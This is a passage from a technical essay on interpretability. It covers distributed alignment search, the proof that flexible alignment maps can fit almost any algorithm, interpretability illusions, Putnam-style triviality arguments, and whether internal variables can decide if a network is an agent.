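A failed swap does not prove that a layer lacks the variable, because the network may have spread the variable over several units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units mix the inputs:

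H₁ = 0.94X₁ − 0.34X₂

H₂ = 0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

The output is "true" if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8. The inputs (1, 1) give a total of 1.88, and every other combination gives less than 1.8.

Suppose an experimenter thinks H₁ carries the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first input should change the answer from "false" to "true". But swapping H₁ replaces −0.34 with 0.60, and the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false".

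The two activations can also be seen as a point on a flat surface, with H₁ and H₂ as the axes. If the experimenter turns the axes by 20 degrees, the point has new coordinates:

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ = X₁

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂ = X₂

Swapping Y₁ and then converting back to H₁ and H₂ gives exactly the activations for (1, 1), and the answer changes to "true". The layer encodes both inputs in directions that do not line up with single neurons.

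*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a distributed abstraction roughly as follows. An invertible function, the alignment map, converts each layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. The high-level model is a distributed abstraction of the network if it is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has a separate group of those coordinates. Because the function is invertible, it loses no information, and an experimenter who alters the coordinates can always convert them back into activations and let the network continue.

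Which alignment maps to allow depends on how networks store information, and researchers disagree about that. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses. Under the first, individual neurons have a special status, and constructive abstraction is enough. Under the second, networks store information along straight directions in activation space, which rotations can find. The third allows non-linear arrangements. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers typically consider the first hypothesis too strong for deep networks. The third is also problematic, because very flexible alignment maps can make almost any hypothesis fit.

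### Distributed alignment search

In a layer with hundreds of units, nobody can guess the right rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find one by training, in a method they call distributed alignment search. The experimenter picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each high-level variable should have. A computer then starts from some rotation R and repeats the following steps for many pairs of base and source:

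1. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each list of activations by R to get the rotated coordinates.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Multiply by the inverse of R to get back to ordinary activations, and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust R slightly so that the predicted answer becomes more probable.

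The quantity that the computer reduces, the loss, is

Loss(R) = − Σ log P(the network gives the predicted answer after the swap),

where the sum runs over all the training pairs. The loss is zero if the network is certain of the predicted answer every time. Only R changes during this process. The network's weights stay frozen, and so does the high-level model. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the method in the same way, with the alignment as the only thing that training alters.

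Later versions of the method require less computation and are more flexible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) learns a small set of directions instead of a full rotation, and uses them to argue that the Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

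The cheese hypothesis would still fail for network 2 under this method, because no rotation of the hidden layer scores more than 9 out of 16. In 12 of the 16 pairs, the two readings differ in the base, the source or both. The layer has the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the predictions for them are opposite, so at most six of those 12 pairs can match their predictions.

In the other four pairs, each input is (1, 1) or (0, 0). When the base and source differ, the predicted choice is "left" in both orders. These two swaps exchange the same coordinates between the same two states, so the totals of their activations still add up to 2. At least one total is therefore 1 or more, and there the network chooses "right" instead of the predicted "left". So at most three of these four pairs are correct, and at most nine altogether.

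### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested distributed alignment search in 2023 on a network that had learned the hierarchical equality task. They represented each object by a list of random numbers and trained the network, which had three hidden layers, on 1.92 million examples. Its output was correct for every test example, including those with objects that were not in the training data.

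They compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches and computes the rest in the final step. The third has a variable for the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the final step. For each model, they trained rotations on 640,000 examples, using layers of 16 and 32 units and varying the number of coordinates.

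For comparison, they also searched groups of neighbouring neurons without any rotation, and tested the assignment of whole neurons closest to the learned rotation. The answers "true" and "false" were equally common, so guessing would score about 0.50.

| Variables in the high-level model | Rotation, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 2 | Rotation, layer 3 | Best neuron group, layer 1 | Neurons closest to the rotation, layer 1 |
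|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network's behaviour alone could not have distinguished these models. The swap results support the models that compare the objects within a pair, and they locate the comparison in the first layer. By the third layer the scores are close to chance, probably because the network has already combined the two comparisons into an answer, much as network 2 no longer has separate readings. Without rotation, an experimenter would have found only weak evidence for any of the models.

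The highest score, 1.00, came from a 16-unit layer in which the two comparisons took up all the coordinates, eight each. Each reported score is the best of three training runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation. This could inflate the scores, although a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable angles, which is very few for memorising 640,000 examples.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the method could score well on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, the search could not raise accuracy above chance. Accuracy did rise when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 input numbers, which they took as confirmation that the search can exploit a large enough random network.

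### What a high score supports

If a high-level model scores well, the network behaves as that model predicts for the swaps and inputs the experimenter tried. It may not do so on other inputs. Suppose the experimenter tests network 2 only on floors where the mouse usually moves as it chose, so that the ice reading is always "yes". The "neither" unit is then always 0, and the "both" unit is 1 exactly when the cheese reading is "yes". Swapping the "both" unit gives the predicted choice in all four pairs. The experimenter would conclude that network 2 has a unit for the cheese reading, but that conclusion would fail on floors where the ice reading is "no".

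An average can also hide rare failures. A score of 0.99 means one swap in a hundred gives the wrong answer, but it doesn't show whether those swaps have anything in common. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues mention an alternative measure by Beckers and colleagues that uses the largest disagreement instead of the average, so a single wrong answer would count as much as a thousand.

The accuracy also depends only on the high-level model's output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises it for ignoring that model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. For example, one high-level model of the mouse network might compare the ice and cheese readings directly, while another first computes "both" and "neither" from them. The two models predict the same choice after every swap of the cheese reading, so they get the same accuracy on this test.

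A variable with a perfect score may still be a combination of other variables rather than a single quantity. In their second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. In one layer, they found coordinates that scored 1.00 as a variable for whether the first sentence's key word implies the second's.

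They then trained a second rotation inside those coordinates, and it could pick out the identity of a single word with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. They concluded that the layer stored the two words separately and had not yet computed how they were related. The same check on the hierarchical equality network gave an accuracy of about 0.50, which suggests that this network had replaced the objects with the result of comparing them.

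The method also doesn't propose variables. As *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes, the researcher supplies the high-level model or the alignment hypothesis, and the experiment tests it. Network 2's score of 9 out of 16 on the cheese hypothesis doesn't indicate what to try next, although the network would score 16 out of 16 on the hypothesis that its hidden units carry "both" and "neither".

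## When an alignment proves too little

An interchange test shows less when the alignment map has more freedom. Distributed alignment search only rotates a layer's activations, but the definition of a distributed abstraction allows any invertible function. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some invertible function aligns the two. If a researcher may use any such function, a perfect score is therefore no evidence that the network uses one algorithm rather than another.

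### The five assumptions

The theorem covers interchange interventions. It assumes the following:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could write them in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images meet this condition. Inputs that can be any real number do not.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
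3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is large enough. It has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that fit the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

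Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the design behind most language models) with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption. This assumption sounds the least plausible, because networks are supposed to discard irrelevant detail. Sutter and colleagues also tested a small network trained on the hierarchical equality task, which involves comparing two pairs of objects. Among 1.28 million random inputs, no two had the same activations, and the result was the same in ten repetitions.

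The network had nearly discarded some of the detail, though. Among inputs that had the same matching pairs, the closest two were typically 0.085 apart at the input and only 0.0003 apart in the third layer. Inputs that differed in whether a pair matched were at least 0.015 apart in that layer. A distance of 0.0003 is still enough for the theorem, because the map only needs the two states to differ.

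The third assumption can fail if a language model's last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, because some words may then be impossible to predict. Sutter and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is rare in practice.

### How the proof works

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time and treats states from ordinary runs differently from states that only a swap can create.

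For ordinary runs, the map encodes each state of the layer in new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole state on its own. Such a code exists because there are only countably many states but uncountably many real numbers. The coordinate assigned to the cheese reading therefore also identifies the ice reading and everything else about the input, and each spare coordinate identifies all of this too.

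A swap then puts the source's cheese coordinate into the base's code. No ordinary run produces this mixed code, so the map's designer is still free to choose which activations it stands for. The designer can recover both inputs from the mixed code, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose activations from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A tiny change to them leaves a clear answer unchanged, so there are enough to assign different activations to every mixed code.

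With this map, the network gives the predicted answer after every swap. But the map contains the algorithm. In each swap, the network contributes only one region of activations for each possible answer. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

In this construction, the fifth assumption matters only when the code is not mixed. The map must then return the network's own activations, so the network's ordinary answer has to be right. Experiments that swap between randomly chosen inputs rarely test this case, which may partly explain why networks that cannot do a task have scored so well.

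### When a layer has lost information

Network 2, the mouse network with units for "both" and "neither", violates the second assumption because its hidden layer cannot distinguish "ice yes, cheese no" from "ice no, cheese yes". These two inputs are called "mixed" here, and the other two "matched". For the hypothesis that the layer contains a separate cheese reading, the table gives the highest score possible under any alignment map.

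| Base and source | Number of pairs | Most that can be correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same matched input | 2 | 2 |
| Two different matched inputs | 2 | 2 |
| One mixed and one matched input | 8 | 4 |
| Two mixed inputs | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **10** |

In the eight pairs with one mixed input, replacing that input with the other mixed one reverses the prediction but doesn't change the layer's activations. The network makes the same choice in both cases, so it matches the prediction in only one. When both inputs are mixed, the swap changes nothing and the network goes left, which matches the prediction in two of the four pairs.

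The best rotation scores 9, but a non-linear map can reach 10 by changing the result of one swap. Swapping the "both" unit when the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1) leaves both units at 1, a state no input produces. Their total is 2, so the network goes right, although the prediction is left. A non-linear alignment map can leave the three ordinary states where they are but exchange the point (1, 1) with the point (0.2, 0.2). When the experimenter converts the coordinates back into activations, each unit becomes 0.2, the total is 0.4, and the network goes left. This raises the score by one without providing any new information about the network.

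The ceiling disappears if the missing information is present anywhere in the layer, even if the network does not use it. Suppose network 3 is network 2 with a third hidden unit that copies the ice reading, and nothing later in the network depends on the copy. Network 3 still chooses by adding "both" and "neither". But its four inputs now produce four different states, so an invertible map can convert each state into a cheese coordinate, an ice coordinate and a third coordinate that is always 0. Any swap of the cheese coordinate produces the code of a real input, which the inverse map converts back into the activations for that input. The score is 16 out of 16, because the map recalculates "both" and "neither" each time.

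No linear map can do this. With a linear map, the total after a swap is a contribution from the base plus a contribution from the source. Take two bases with different ice readings and two sources with different cheese readings. Two of the four combinations should give totals above one half, and the other two should not. But the first two totals have the same sum as the other two, so at least one of the four choices must be wrong. The 16 base-source pairs divide into four such groups, so a linear map gets at most 12 right.

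### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map on the hierarchical equality task, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. The simplest map selects whole neurons, the second is linear, and the third is a reversible neural network, in which every step can be undone. They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and scored them on 10,000 new ones.

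With linear maps, scores for the algorithms that compare the objects within a pair fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original experiments, but they stayed close to 1.00 in every layer with the non-linear map. The conclusion that the comparisons happen in the first layer therefore depends on considering only linear maps.

An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored near 0.50 with every map, although a perfect map should exist in theory. The reversible network was probably too small to represent that map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the network on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 0.99 on those swaps, but with the full training set it never exceeded 0.55, even on the training data.

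The most flexible maps also scored over 0.80 on networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing about equality, and guessing would have scored about 0.50, so the maps must have supplied most of the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues found the same with language models. In their example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. They looked for this variable in the middle layer of each of four openly available language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters.

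With a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned with the fully trained 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, but less well than with their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models may bunch together late in training, which would make the input harder to recover.

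The 410-million-parameter model starts to do the task well after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training and even before it began. Linear maps came close to that only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so linear maps may also supply part of an algorithm.

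### Two rival algorithms

These results show that a flexible map can find an algorithm that isn't there. A further experiment tests whether it can tell which of two algorithms a trained network uses. The input is six objects in three pairs, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. Sutter and colleagues consider two ways of working this out:

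- "And-or-and" checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds.
- "And-or" checks the middle pair, checks whether either outer pair matches, and answers "true" if both checks succeed.

The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different internal variables. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to encode the first algorithm's variables in their second layer, and others to encode the second algorithm's variables there. They then froze the networks and tested both algorithms on each network.

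| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the other algorithm | Non-linear map, the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| And-or | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | 1.00 |

This is stronger evidence than the results on random networks, because the experimenters knew the right answer. The linear maps identified the correct algorithm in both cases. With the non-linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored about as well as the right one.

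### More than one explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of this kind are ever unique. They borrow identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one value for it.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" (Méloux et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of explaining a network. A researcher can look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret what it does. Or the researcher can start with an algorithm and search the activations for its variables, as in distributed alignment search. Neither method gave a unique result in the paper's experiments. With the first, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.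 With the second, several algorithms could align with one network, and one algorithm could align with several subspaces (sets of directions in the space of activations) of the same network.

Two explanations of a network can both be correct if one is a less detailed version of the other. For example, one algorithm might have a variable for each pair's comparison, and another might have a variable for only the first pair. And-or and and-or-and are not related this way, so a method that accepts both does not establish how the network reaches its answer. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic response of requiring only that an explanation let people predict or control the network. That would be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but not for a researcher who wants to know which variables the network uses.

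### Misleading subspaces

Because one algorithm may align with several subspaces, researchers have disputed whether linear maps are safe. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a subspace can change the output as if a certain feature had changed, even though the network does not normally use that subspace. The swap can do this by activating what they call a dormant pathway.

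A small network shows how this can happen. Suppose it goes right whenever the cheese reading is "yes", and it has three hidden units:

- unit 1 copies the cheese reading, and the output depends on it;
- unit 2 also copies the cheese reading, but the output does not depend on it;
- unit 3 is 0 for every input, but the output would depend on it if it changed.

The network goes right if unit 1 plus twice unit 3 is more than one half. In ordinary runs, unit 1 alone determines the choice.

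Suppose we rotate the axes for units 2 and 3 by 45 degrees and swap only the coordinate that points halfway between them. If the base reading is "no" and the source reading is "yes", the swap raises both units from 0 to one half. Unit 3 now adds 1 to the total, so the network goes right, as predicted. If the base reading is "yes" and the source reading is "no", unit 3 becomes minus one half, the total falls from 1 to 0, and the network goes left. When the two readings are the same, nothing changes. Like unit 1, the coordinate therefore gets a perfect score, even though it combines a unit that has no effect with a unit that never varies.

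Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues argue that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the later conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

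The small network suggests that both sides are partly right. The halfway coordinate varies with the cheese reading, and changing it changes the choice, so someone who wants to control the network can use it. But it does not describe how the network normally chooses. An experimenter could discover this by swapping units 2 and 3 separately, since neither swap has any effect alone, or by holding unit 3 at 0 while swapping the halfway coordinate. Makelov and colleagues examine what further evidence would show that a subspace is faithful to the network's own computation, rather than rejecting subspace swaps.

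### Does a rock implement every computation?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the new theorem with the "triviality arguments" that Hilary Putnam published in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. Both philosophers were arguing against the view that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in a way that preserves their order.

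On that view, even a rock implements a computation. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B. A rock lies in the sun from nine o'clock to noon, getting steadily warmer. An observer can label its temperature at nine "A", at ten "B", at eleven "A" and at noon "B". Under these labels, the rock passes through the machine's states in the right order, so it counts as implementing the machine. With different labels, it would count as implementing a different machine.

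David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that implementing a computation requires more than a sequence of labels. In his account, the computation's state has several components. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, even in circumstances that never arose. No change to a part of the rock at ten o'clock would make it behave at eleven as the machine would after the corresponding change.

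A distributed abstraction seems to satisfy Chalmers's requirements. Each variable has its own coordinates, and the interchange interventions test what would happen if that variable had a different value. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. They think it probably applies to every causal account of implementation philosophers have proposed.

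The theorem is narrower than the claim about rocks in one respect. It applies only to a network that already gives the right answer for every input and keeps all the information about the input on the way, and a rock does neither. But this is less reassuring given the experiments in which untrained networks scored highly without solving their tasks.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion that, if any invertible map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They accept it because the alignment provides control, in the sense that for every change to the algorithm's variables, some operation on the network has the matching effect. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

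Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the hierarchical equality task that computes its answer from all four objects in one step. Another part of the circuit records whether the first pair matches, but the output does not depend on this record. An invertible translation turns the circuit into the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Under this translation, the comparison of the second pair corresponds to whether the record agrees with the final answer. To set one of the comparisons, an experimenter has to replace the rule by which the circuit computes its answer, which is much more drastic than changing an activation. Many people would say that the circuit does not really use the two-comparison algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

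A good explanation, in their view, should help predict what a system will do in untested situations. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and faces, and the proposed explanation is that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. The child should then also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. An alignment map built only for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success or failure with arrows.

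This answer convincingly explains why some alignments are worthless, but it implies that a researcher who reports that a network implements an algorithm has said almost nothing until they specify which maps they allowed and what the alignment predicts. *Position* (2026) similarly calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions on which their causal claims about networks depend.

### Restricting the map

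The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. This works well in the experiments above, where linear maps distinguish and-or from and-or-and, cannot align the cheese hypothesis with network 3, and have scores on the name task that follow the model's ability. An independent reason to prefer them is that each layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. A later layer can therefore easily read information that lies along a straight line, but it would need further computation to extract information from a complicated arrangement.

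This remedy assumes that networks encode information linearly, and the evidence for that is disputed. Sutter and colleagues cite research showing that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, which they count as evidence against linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, and they describe features like the circle as linear but multidimensional. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane, even though no single direction within it represents the day of the week. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols provide a clearer exception. They stored a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, and no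 rotation can separate the two.

If a network encodes a variable non-linearly, a linear search will miss it, and the low score will look like evidence that the variable is absent. A linear search can also find misleading alignments. An ordinary rotation produced the misleading coordinate in the three-unit network, and rotations can score above chance on large random networks.

### Putting a price on complexity

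A researcher could allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity, so that an alignment that needs eight layers of computation would get less weight than one that needs a rotation. Results on the 410-million-parameter model suggest that this could be informative, because the model's alignment became simpler as it trained. Eight-layer maps reached a perfect score from the start, but maps with one or two layers did so only later in training.

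Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance an alignment map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. They compare it with an earlier debate about probes, which are small models that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the variable by itself, so a high score does not show that the network represents it. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting how many bits it takes to describe the probe's results. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the debate.

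Penalizing complex maps also assumes something about how networks encode variables, though less obviously. A map is simple or complex only relative to some set of basic operations. If rotations carry a small penalty and everything else a large one, the researcher has assumed that networks mostly encode variables as directions. Someone who believed that networks store variables in the lengths of vectors could reasonably give lengths the small penalty instead, and might then prefer a different algorithm.

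Accuracy should not always decide which algorithm to choose. Suppose a network usually compares two objects correctly but treats one particular pair of different objects as equal. An algorithm with the same mistake built in fits the network perfectly, while the correct algorithm does not. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the correct algorithm may still explain more, partly because it is simpler and partly because it lets a researcher say that the network misrepresents those two objects. The formal definition of causal abstraction does not easily allow for this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the definition's strict standard of equivalence makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations.

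### Untrained networks and new inputs

Researchers can use untrained networks as controls without assuming anything about how information is encoded. They train the same kind of map on the trained network and on a copy with random weights, and count only the difference between the scores. They need to assume only that a random network does not already use the algorithm, which is fairly safe. For the non-linear maps on the name task, the difference is zero, or negative for the small models, which scored better before training than after it. A researcher who had run this control would have rejected the perfect scores.

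The control is less useful for choosing between algorithms. If a network has learned and-or, a non-linear map may align and-or-and with that network more easily than with a random one, because training has made it easier to tell whether each pair matches. A difference in scores can therefore reflect information that has become easier to extract, even if the network does not use that information as and-or-and does.

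Held-out inputs test whether a map has learned something general. In the main experiments on the name task, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training data, and they did not expose the non-linear map's false alignment of the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. When Sutter and colleagues tested with completely different names, that alignment disappeared. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly with the new names, and a linear map scored reasonably well.

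This remedy does not assume a form of encoding either, but the researcher has to decide which inputs are different enough. Testing on new inputs also fails to identify the right algorithm in the and-or experiment. The objects there are random lists of numbers, so practically every object in the test data was new, and both algorithms still scored high with the non-linear maps. Only the restriction to linear maps has been shown to identify the right algorithm there, and it assumes a form of encoding.

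A more demanding test would use the alignment to predict behaviour that wasn't used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models and then used those variables to predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. The variables helped to predict the model's behaviour on variants that could confound other prediction methods. A map that had only memorised its training swaps would not be expected to help with these predictions.

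## Whether internal variables can settle an agency verdict

Sometimes two sets of variables both describe a network acceptably, but only one leads to the verdict that it contains an agent. An analyst might hope to choose between them by looking inside the network. That would require four premises:

1. The agency verdict depends on the choice of variables.
2. Causal abstraction selects variables by facts about the network.
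3. If a high-level model aligns with the network under a suitably restricted map, this is evidence that the network carries the model's variables.
4. The variables that a definition of agency needs have counterparts inside the network.

The first premise is true of some systems. The actor-critic system contains one agent or two, and the informed mouse network contains one or none, depending on the variables chosen. The premise is false of the rock in the water pipe, but the verdict on the rock can be settled without internal variables.

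The third premise depends on restricting which maps are allowed between the algorithm and the network. If any invertible map is allowed, almost any algorithm fits a capable network. Linear maps have identified the right algorithm in tests where the experimenters already knew which one the network used. A good linear alignment is therefore evidence that a network uses a given algorithm, at least for the inputs tested and for networks that store variables as directions. The second and fourth premises face more serious objections.

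### Someone has to propose the variables

An interchange test can only assess a hypothesis that somebody has already proposed about how to solve the task. Sutter and colleagues call such a hypothesis an algorithm.

With two yes-or-no readings, a researcher could test every possible yes-or-no variable, because there are four possible inputs and 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". With 20 readings, there are about a million possible inputs, and the number of ways to sort them has more than 300,000 digits. Researchers therefore test the few variables that occur to them, usually the ones they already use to describe the task.

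More than one proposed set of variables can also pass the interchange test. In network 2, the cheese reading passes at the input, "both" and "neither" pass in the hidden layer, and the choice passes at the output. Each set is correct at its own location, and nothing about the network determines which location is right for a question about agency.

Causal abstraction is better for rejecting variables than for selecting them. It is still useful because, once an analyst has fixed the hypothesis, the layer, the permitted maps and the test inputs, the score does not depend on what the analyst hopes to find.

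### Outcomes lie outside the network

A network contains only two of the six variables in the mouse model: the choice (its output) and the decision rule (its weights, perhaps together with its readings). The mouse's position, its meal, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese are outside the network, which can at most represent them.

A representation may not match the thing it represents. Network 1 has a hidden unit that copies the cheese reading. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the unit, the cheese or both, on ice where the mouse moves as chosen with probability 0.75.

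| What the experimenter does | Cheese unit | Choice | Chance of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cheese on the right with probability 0.9) | 1 | right | 0.70 |
| Moves the cheese (on the right with probability 0.1) | 0 | left | 0.70 |
| Sets the unit to 0 and leaves the cheese alone | 0 | left | 0.30 |
| Moves the cheese while the sensor is stuck | 1 | right | 0.30 |

Moving the cheese and changing the unit have the same effect on the choice, but only moving the cheese makes "left" a good choice. A definition of agency that concerns how actions affect the world requires interventions on the world, such as moving the cheese, whereas interchange interventions change units inside the network.

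They also cannot show what a unit represents. If an engineer connected the second input to a thermometer instead of a cheese detector, network 1 would get the same score as before on every swap, because the swaps never involve anything outside the network. In their account of computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues likewise treat the questions of which mappings to allow and what a system represents as intertwined.

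Some of the counterparts may not exist. Network 1 compares its two readings without predicting where the mouse will land or whether it will eat. It represents the cheese's usual place, but nothing in it represents getting the cheese, which is the utility in the mouse model.

### A joint model of network and environment

A defender of the fourth premise can reply that the analyst should put the network and its environment into one causal model. For network 1, a chain would run from the cheese's usual place to the cheese reading, the hidden unit, the choice, the mouse's position and finally the meal. Such a model would have to include:

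- the outcomes and mechanisms in the environment;
- the sensors, including the ways they can fail;
- the internal variables, with the layer and the alignment map that tie each one to activations;
- the link from the network's output to actual movement;
- the process that made the internal variables track the environment, such as training or calibration;
- whether each intervention lasts for one episode or holds in all of them.

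Kenton and colleagues' recommender, whose diagram includes both a user and a model of that user, is one of the closest published examples. It shows why the history of the internal variables matters. If the predicted clicks come from data on past users, a change in how people react to content affects the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues think the scheme's designers probably had in mind a different procedure without this link, but the ordinary diagram is the same for both. They conclude that incentive analysis based on such diagrams is reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

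A joint model also creates a problem for the procedure in *Discovering Agents*. If the model includes the cheese reading, the experimenter has to hold it fixed while testing for an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule, so moving the cheese no longer changes the choice and the direct arrow disappears. The reading also doesn't fit the definition of the model, because it would again have two mechanisms if it were an object-level variable, and would have no object-level variable of its own if it were a mechanism.

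The definition would therefore need to be extended to count chains as well as single arrows. Kenton and colleagues already interpret a chain of mechanisms in the recommender as goal-directed influence, but Algorithm 2 uses only terminal edges. An analyst could instead check the internal links first and then drop the internal variables from the model. This would restore the direct arrow and the original model's verdict, so the inside of the network would not have affected the verdict.

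### Two networks with the same behaviour

Any definition stated in terms of actions and outcomes gives networks 1 and 2 the same verdict, although only network 1's hidden layer has a separate variable for the cheese. If that difference matters, using internal variables to reach a verdict means either adding a requirement to the definition of agency or answering a different question.

The case for an added requirement starts from the idea that an agent acts because it expects a certain result. Kenton and colleagues put "expects it" in quotation marks, but anyone who takes the expectation literally will want to find it in the network. The internal difference also matters in practice. Suppose an engineer connects a second output to the hidden layer, a lamp that should light up when the cheese is usually on the right. In network 1, the cheese unit can control the lamp. In network 2, no lamp connected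 to that layer can work, because the layer no longer carries the cheese reading. So network 1 has information about the cheese that it could use for other purposes.

The requirement has odd results, though. Replacing network 1 with network 2 in a robot would remove an agent without changing anything the robot does. The mouse would not count as an agent until a neuroscientist found the right variable in its brain. The requirement also has to specify a layer, because both networks have a separate cheese reading at the input.

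On the other interpretation, the internal variables explain how a system adapts, and the definition of agency concerns only whether it adapts. This keeps the definition simple and still gives researchers a reason to look inside, since the explanation may predict what the system will do after someone edits it or connects it to something new. But it gives up the hope that internal variables could settle whether a system is an agent. In one model of the informed mouse network, the readings are observations that vary between episodes, while in the other they are information about a lasting change. Which description is correct depends on the ice, the cheese and how the experimenter uses the readings, and the weights and activations can be identical in both cases.

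The second interpretation seems better for the causal definition as it stands. The first is reasonable for someone who openly proposes a narrower concept, such as an agent that represents what it pursues, and specifies which representation would be enough.

### What adapting to every change requires

A defender of the added requirement might argue that it excludes very little, because any sufficiently capable agent has to represent its environment. Two theorems about world models seem to support this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since people use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict the effects of actions, but each theorem defines it exactly.

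Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility. They start from the same idea of agency as Kenton and colleagues and ask what an agent must have learned to adapt well. Their main assumptions are:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk.
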